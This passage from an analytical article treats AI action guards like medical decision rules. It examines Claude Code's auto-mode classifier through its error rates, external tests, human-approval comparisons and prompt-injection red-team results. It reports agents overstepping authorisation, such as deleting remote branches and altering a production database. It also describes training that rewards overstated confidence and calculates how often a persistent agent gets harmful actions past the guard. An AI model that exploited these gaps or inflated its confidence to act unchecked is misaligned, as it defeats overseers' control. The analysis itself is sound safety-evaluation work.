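The middle column assumes a prevalence of 0.1%. The last column gives the number of cases needed to detect the same doubling, with similar error rates, if the company runs an existing library of harmful actions through the current guard. By contrast, reviewers need only about 900 acceptable actions to notice that a false-positive rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. A company that relies on ordinary audits will therefore notice a rise in false positives much sooner than a rise in missed harmful actions.

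More harm among the allowed actions can also mean that prevalence has doubled while the miss rate is unchanged. The stopped actions help to tell which has happened, because about 6% of stops will be justified if the miss rate has doubled and about 14% if prevalence has. A sample of 100 stopped actions would usually show which figure is closer, provided the false-positive rate hasn't changed too.

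Rerunning a library of cases takes little effort, but it can't reveal kinds of harm that the library doesn't include, and the results become less informative if developers keep adjusting the guard until it passes. Random audits can find new kinds of harm, even when they are too small to measure the miss rate. If reviewers label 1,000 allowed actions and find no harm, the share of allowed actions that are harmful is probably below 0.3%. That would be reassuring for edits to backed-up files but not for payments.

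### Agents that adapt to the score

The most important difference between agents and patients is that an agent can change in response to the confidence threshold, while a disease doesn't change in response to the threshold of the test for it. An agent can change this way if its developers train it, or choose between versions of it, based on the confidence score. This matters because the score can then become less accurate exactly where the rule relies on it.

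Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Suppose an agent states its own confidence, acts only if that is at least 0.85, and earns 1 only for each task it completes correctly. If it has a 60% chance of being right and says so, it must escalate the task and earns nothing. If it states 0.85 instead, it can act and earns 0.6 on average. Training would therefore favour high stated confidence, even without any intention to deceive.

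Researchers have tested milder versions of this problem on questions with checkable answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with rewards for correct answers to maths problems. Accuracy improved, but the model also became more confident in its wrong answers, even though nothing in the reward favoured high confidence. On problems from a maths competition, a measure of its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested rewards that favoured high or low confidence and found that models tended to develop the corresponding bias.

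Rewards can also improve calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a proper scoring rule to the reward for a correct answer. Under this rule, a model's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. The paper proves that, for a suitable scoring rule, the combined reward favours answers that are both accurate and well calibrated. In its experiments, training with this reward substantially improved calibration while maintaining accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* found that existing methods of this general kind lose some accuracy, so the effect on accuracy may depend on the model and the task. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that a model whose stated confidence starts out in a narrow range explores too few alternatives during this training. Widening the range beforehand improved both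 calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

The proof doesn't carry over to an agent whose confidence decides whether it may act. Take the Brier penalty, (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 if the agent is right and 0 if it is wrong. An agent with a true chance *p* of being right loses on average

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

At *p* = 0.60, stating 0.85 instead of 0.60 adds 0.25², or about 0.06, to the expected penalty. When the model only answers questions, nothing offsets this. When stating 0.85 also lets the agent act and gain 0.6 on average, that gain is almost ten times the added penalty. Multiplying the penalty by ten removes the advantage of overstating at *p* = 0.60, but not at 0.61 or above.

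Giving the training reward the same costs as the rule works better. If a wrong action costs 4, an escalation costs 1 and a correct action costs nothing, the agent gains from acting only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, which matches the cost formula's threshold. However, this depends on the grader catching wrong actions. If it catches only half of them, a wrong action costs 2 on average in training, and training will favour acting whenever the agent is more than 50% likely to be right.

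Developers can create the same problem without training on the score. Suppose they compare ten equally accurate versions of an agent and keep the one that escalates least. If the versions' overconfidence varies with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the chosen version will be about 8 points more overconfident than the average one. The problem can also arise with a separate guard, since developers can train or choose an agent by how often the guard approves its actions.

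None of these papers studied an agent trained behind a threshold rule, so they don't show how large the effect would be in practice. But they give good reason to keep the score out of the training reward where possible and, after every round of training, to test it on labelled cases not used in that training. A fall in escalations should also prompt a test, because only labelled outcomes can show whether the agent has become more capable or has become more confident without being right more often.

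### A schedule of triggers and minimum tests

The schedule below combines the medical methods with the calculations above and is not an adopted standard. It assumes that the company has a library of actions, labelled harmful or acceptable, that developers don't use for training or tuning. "The library test" means running the frozen rule on about 900 acceptable cases and on at least 59 independent harmful ones for a sensitivity target of 95%, or at least 299 for 99%. To pass, the rule must catch every harmful case.

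| Trigger | Minimum test | Until the rule passes |
|---|---|---|
| New model, prompt or guard | Library test, compared with both the first approved version and the latest; then a silent run on the new agent's own actions | Keep the old version |
| New tool | Library test with harmful cases that involve the new tool | A human approves each use of the tool |
| New kind of task or user group | Library test with cases from the new setting | A human approves actions in that setting |
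| Training or selection that could have affected the score | Library test on unused cases; compare confidence in wrong actions before and after | Keep the old version |
| Harm found in audits or incident reports doubles | Label 100 stopped actions to separate prevalence from misses; recalculate any threshold based on costs | Use a stricter threshold |
| The share of actions stopped rises or falls by half, or missing inputs double | Check the guard's inputs; label 100 stopped and 1,000 allowed actions | Use a stricter threshold |
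| The rule allows a serious harm | Find the cause; add similar cases to the library; repeat the library test | A human approves actions of that kind |
| Three months without another trigger | Library test; label 100 stopped and 1,000 allowed actions | Treat a failure as a new trigger |

The 50% figure for stops and the three-month figure are judgments that a company should adjust to its own volume and risks. The requirement of no misses is strict. A guard with a true sensitivity of 98% would fail the 59-case test about 70% of the time, even though it exceeds the 95% target. With 124 cases and two misses allowed, it would pass slightly more than half the time. The company has to choose between the two tests before testing starts.

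## Claude Code's action classifier, examined stage by stage

Auto mode is a guard Anthropic built for its coding agent, Claude Code. A second model reviews the agent's proposed commands and blocks those it judges dangerous or unauthorised, so the user no longer has to approve each one. Anthropic and outside researchers have published error rates for it, and Anthropic has compared it with human reviewers, so we can check how many of the medical stages this widely used guard has been through.

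### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives two reasons for building the feature. First, users approved nearly every permission request, and people who face constant requests stop paying attention to them. Second, the company had logged incidents in which the agent overstepped. In one, it misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository. In another, it tried to change the structure of a production database.

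Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first tier runs without review and includes built-in tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and specific commands the user has approved in advance. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project folder, which also run without review because the user can inspect them later through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, is in the third tier and goes to the classifier.

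The classifier has two stages. The first outputs a single word, "yes" to block the action or "no" to allow it. If it outputs "yes", the same model reasons step by step in the second stage and makes the final decision. Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations and the results of its commands so that neither a persuasive agent nor hostile text in a web page could sway the classifier directly.

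Both stages set their threshold through the wording of a prompt, not by comparing a confidence score with a number. The first stage's prompt includes the instruction to "err on the side of blocking", and the second stage's prompt calls for careful reasoning. Auto mode is therefore a threshold rule only in a loose sense. Nobody can raise its threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 or plot its error rates at every setting, and a new wording or a new model moves the threshold by an unknown amount. The model computes a probability for the word "yes" before writing it, so Anthropic could apply a numerical threshold by comparing that probability with a value chosen on labelled cases.

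Much of the classifier's task is judging whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* distinguishes hard rules, which block an action whatever the user wants, from soft rules, which a specific request overrides. For example, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but a request to force-push a particular branch does. One hard rule forbids sending data outside the organisation's trusted systems.

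When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. These limits count blocks and don't measure confidence. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total.

The limits only partly contain an agent that keeps trying. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and its misses are independent, an agent that proposes three harmful actions in a row has a 43% chance of getting at least one through before Claude Code asks the user.

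### Derivation from 52 recorded actions

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of cases.

| Cases | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Acceptable actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 recorded overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

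The second stage reversed about 95% of the first stage's needless blocks, but also about 11% of its correct blocks on the real overeager actions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common harmful actions are, which Anthropic doesn't report. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the second stage would prevent about 8,100 needless blocks in 100,000 actions and let about ten more harmful actions through. At that rate, it is worthwhile if a harmful action is less than about 780 times as bad as a needless block.

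A needless block usually only forces a retry, so losing a production database could easily be worse by more than that ratio. But needless blocks also count towards the limit of 20. On average, a session would reach that limit and return to manual approval after about 235 calls with the first stage alone, or about 5,000 with both stages. Anthropic states neither a cost ratio nor a tolerated miss rate, so the article doesn't show how it weighed missed actions against needless blocks.

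A miss rate of 17% corresponds to nine of the 52 overeager actions. (The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of them, so it may be an average over several runs.) The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a 95% interval for a proportion *p* observed in *n* cases, gives

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))]/(1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 9/52, *n* = 52 and *z* = 1.96, this is (0.210 ± 0.109)/1.074, so the classifier might miss anywhere from about 9% to 30% of harmful actions. Showing a sensitivity of 95% would take 59 cases even with no misses, and this test had only 52.

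The interval accounts only for chance, and the true miss rate could be higher for two reasons. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to recognise. Anthropic also used the 52 actions to design the classifier. It tuned the first stage on them, and it left the agent's explanations and command results out of the input partly because including them made performance on these cases worse. The 17% miss rate was therefore measured on the derivation cohort and not corrected for optimism.

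In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

### External tests by other researchers

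In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on tasks where it was unclear how much the user had authorised. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance work, such as deleting old branches and cancelling jobs. Every prompt made the user's goal clear, but the prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how much the action could affect and how high the stakes were.

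Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper, reports that Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. Another Claude model, Opus, judged whether each was authorised, and people checked its judgements.

| | Unauthorised | Authorised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the action | 27 | 22 | 49 |
| Auto mode let it run | 115 | 89 | 204 |
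| Total | 142 | 111 | 253 |

Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones. Some of the actions were outside the classifier's scope. Among those it judged, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

By either count, auto mode blocked authorised actions slightly more often than unauthorised ones, so blocking the same number at random would have done about as well. A stricter prompt would probably not help much with such cases, because the classifier is poor at telling the two kinds of action apart. Its blocks seem to have depended more on how risky the setting looked. Its false-positive rate was 9.2% in low-risk development environments and 34.8% in shared environments where a mistake would have a large impact.

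Ji and colleagues rightly don't regard their 81% as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, because the two figures estimate different quantities. The 17% is the miss rate for harmful actions that people noticed during ordinary work at Anthropic. The 81% is the miss rate for unauthorised actions in tasks designed to place permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and it includes actions that the classifier never judged.

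A single guard can produce both figures. Suppose it misses 10% of harmful actions when the request is clear and 80% when it is ambiguous. If one harmful action in ten follows an ambiguous request, the guard's overall miss rate is 17%. On a benchmark of only ambiguous requests, it is 80%. At a company where half the harmful actions follow ambiguous requests, it would be 45%. To know its own miss rate, a company therefore has to find out how its users phrase their requests.

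In October 2026, Wu and colleagues published another outside test, using commands whose text doesn't reveal their effects. The same build command may delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a script it runs. On 682 tasks that invited various kinds of harm, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% without any approval step. On 102 tasks with harmful code hidden in a tool, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%, a difference of nine tasks that could be due to chance. Auto mode also blocked the command in 3.9% of matching tasks where the tool was harmless.

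Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with another company's agent model and an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their results don't describe the product that Anthropic's customers use. Their comparison with no approval also changed more than the approval step, because the agent without approval ran in a different program. A better-controlled comparison kept Claude Code and both models the same, but replaced the classifier's decision with one based on a trial run in an isolated copy of the project. Harm on the hidden-code tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The original classifier evidently lacked information about what the commands would do, and changing the threshold could not have supplied it.

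### Comparisons with human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares auto mode with the manual approval it replaces. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it had no harmful effect. Anthropic also measured how auto mode handled the same commands.

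| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so adding equally inattentive reviewers to auto mode would have helped little. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

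The study directly measures the share of wrong proposals that reviewers deny, which approval rates can't show. But the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and developers might read more carefully when their own database is at stake. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, unlike the ambiguous cases Ji and colleagues used.

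Anthropic doesn't report how many acceptable commands the testers or the classifier blocked in these sessions. A reviewer who blocked everything would have caught 100% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used. If it used only a few, the 1,053 results represent far fewer independent tests of the classifier.

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the natural explanation. But if the vendor didn't choose at random when the dangerous command appeared, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who approved fastest.

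Anthropic ran a second comparison on real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm counted as severe if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

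This comparison uses data from actual use, and Anthropic didn't assign the modes at random. People had to opt in to auto mode at the time, and those who did may have had different skills or given the agent different work. The analysis also covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with severe unintended harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions with severe harm would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though auto mode prevented no harm. The direction of any such bias is unknown because Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode.

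Anthropic designed or commissioned both comparisons and has a commercial interest in the result. Both use manual approval as the control, but Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. People who work that way need to know how auto mode compares with no permission checks.

When Anthropic changed the default in August, it had a chance to answer these questions. It could have given the new default to a random half of eligible organisations first, then compared serious harm across all sessions in the two halves. It doesn't report having done so.

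### What no successes in 720 attacks can show

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against attackers. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which material the agent reads contains hidden instructions, and kept the scenarios from Anthropic. Each scenario ran ten times against each of three Claude models in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded.

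If the 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same attack on the same task. If an attack either always works or never works against a given model, the nine repeats add no information, so there are effectively only 72 tests and the bound rises to 3/72, or about 4%. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same scenario, the earlier correction for clustered data gives the equivalent of 131 independent attempts and a bound of about 2.3%. Repeated runs help detect attacks that work only occasionally, but they can't replace a wider variety of attacks.

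The test also provides little evidence of how much auto mode itself contributed. The attacks succeeded in only 0.09% of attempts when Anthropic's latest models ran without permission checks. If that figure covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, there would be a 13% chance of seeing no successful attacks even if auto mode did nothing. Some of the attacks did work against a competing agent with its own automatic reviewer, where 5.83% of attempts succeeded.

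Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model and didn't adapt them to auto mode, which a determined attacker would do. Willison wants more independent confirmation before concluding that Anthropic has solved this problem, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack through a malicious software package.

### What changed by October 2026

Anthropic changed the classifier after measuring it in March. It originally ran on Sonnet 4.6. In September, according to Anthropic, it ran on Sonnet 5 by default and on other models in some circumstances. It also received new information, such as a project's standing instructions and whether there was unsaved work that a command might discard.

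Anthropic also rewrote many of the rules. Some changes made them stricter, such as a new rule against printing live passwords or access tokens, and others made them looser. For example, versions before 2.1.203 blocked the agent from sending changes directly to a repository's main branch. Version 2.1.211 allows this for most branches, although the classifier still checks the content.

The rule for returning to human approval also changed. In March, a run with no user present stopped after three consecutive blocks or 20 in total. By September, Claude Code refused the blocked action but let the agent keep working. An agent running overnight can therefore make many more attempts than the original design allowed.

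The people using auto mode also changed. It became the default on several subscription plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps. By 2 December, Anthropic listed it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions in new versions of Claude Code on all plans. Many of these users never chose auto mode, and their work may not resemble that of the Anthropic employees whose actions supplied the first test cases. Organisations can also add rules in plain English, so the classifier's error rates may differ between two companies that both use auto mode.

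The best evidence from retesting comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. Apollo retested the classifier on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

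Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across both sets combined. This figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so it is probably a little optimistic. If the separate set also started at 12%, its new miss rate would be about 8%. Anthropic doesn't say in the article whether the stronger classifier blocked more acceptable actions.

Trajectory Labs tested version 2.1.205, which came out before the looser rule on sending changes to a repository. The August article gives no new error rates for the 10,000 ordinary calls or the 52 overeager actions. The closest figure it gives is that about 10% of one customer's sessions since mid-May had included a block, which doesn't measure how often the classifier was wrong.

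Judged by the medical sequence, auto mode's record by October 2026 was as follows.

| Stage | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that the rule is needed | Met | Anthropic logged real incidents, and testers approved most dangerous commands |
| Derivation | Partly met | Anthropic used recorded cases and published error rates, but had only 52 real harmful actions and stated no target |
| Internal validation | Missing | The main miss rate comes from cases that Anthropic also used for tuning |
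| External validation | Partly met | Outsiders tested the guard on unusual tasks or with other models, but not on a sample of customers' ordinary work |
| Impact study | Partly met | The tester study measured blocked commands rather than harm, and the session comparison wasn't randomised |
| Revalidation | Partly met | Apollo retested the strengthened classifier, but Anthropic published no repeat of the March tests |

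Anthropic could close the easiest gap by repeating the March tests, since it already has the cases and can run both versions of the classifier on them. However, 52 harmful actions are too few to detect a moderate change. If the new classifier caught four of the nine actions the old one missed, and still caught everything the old one did, the improvement could still be due to chance. Anthropic said in March it would keep expanding this set. A larger set would make a repeat more informative, provided that Anthropic kept some of the new cases out of its tuning.
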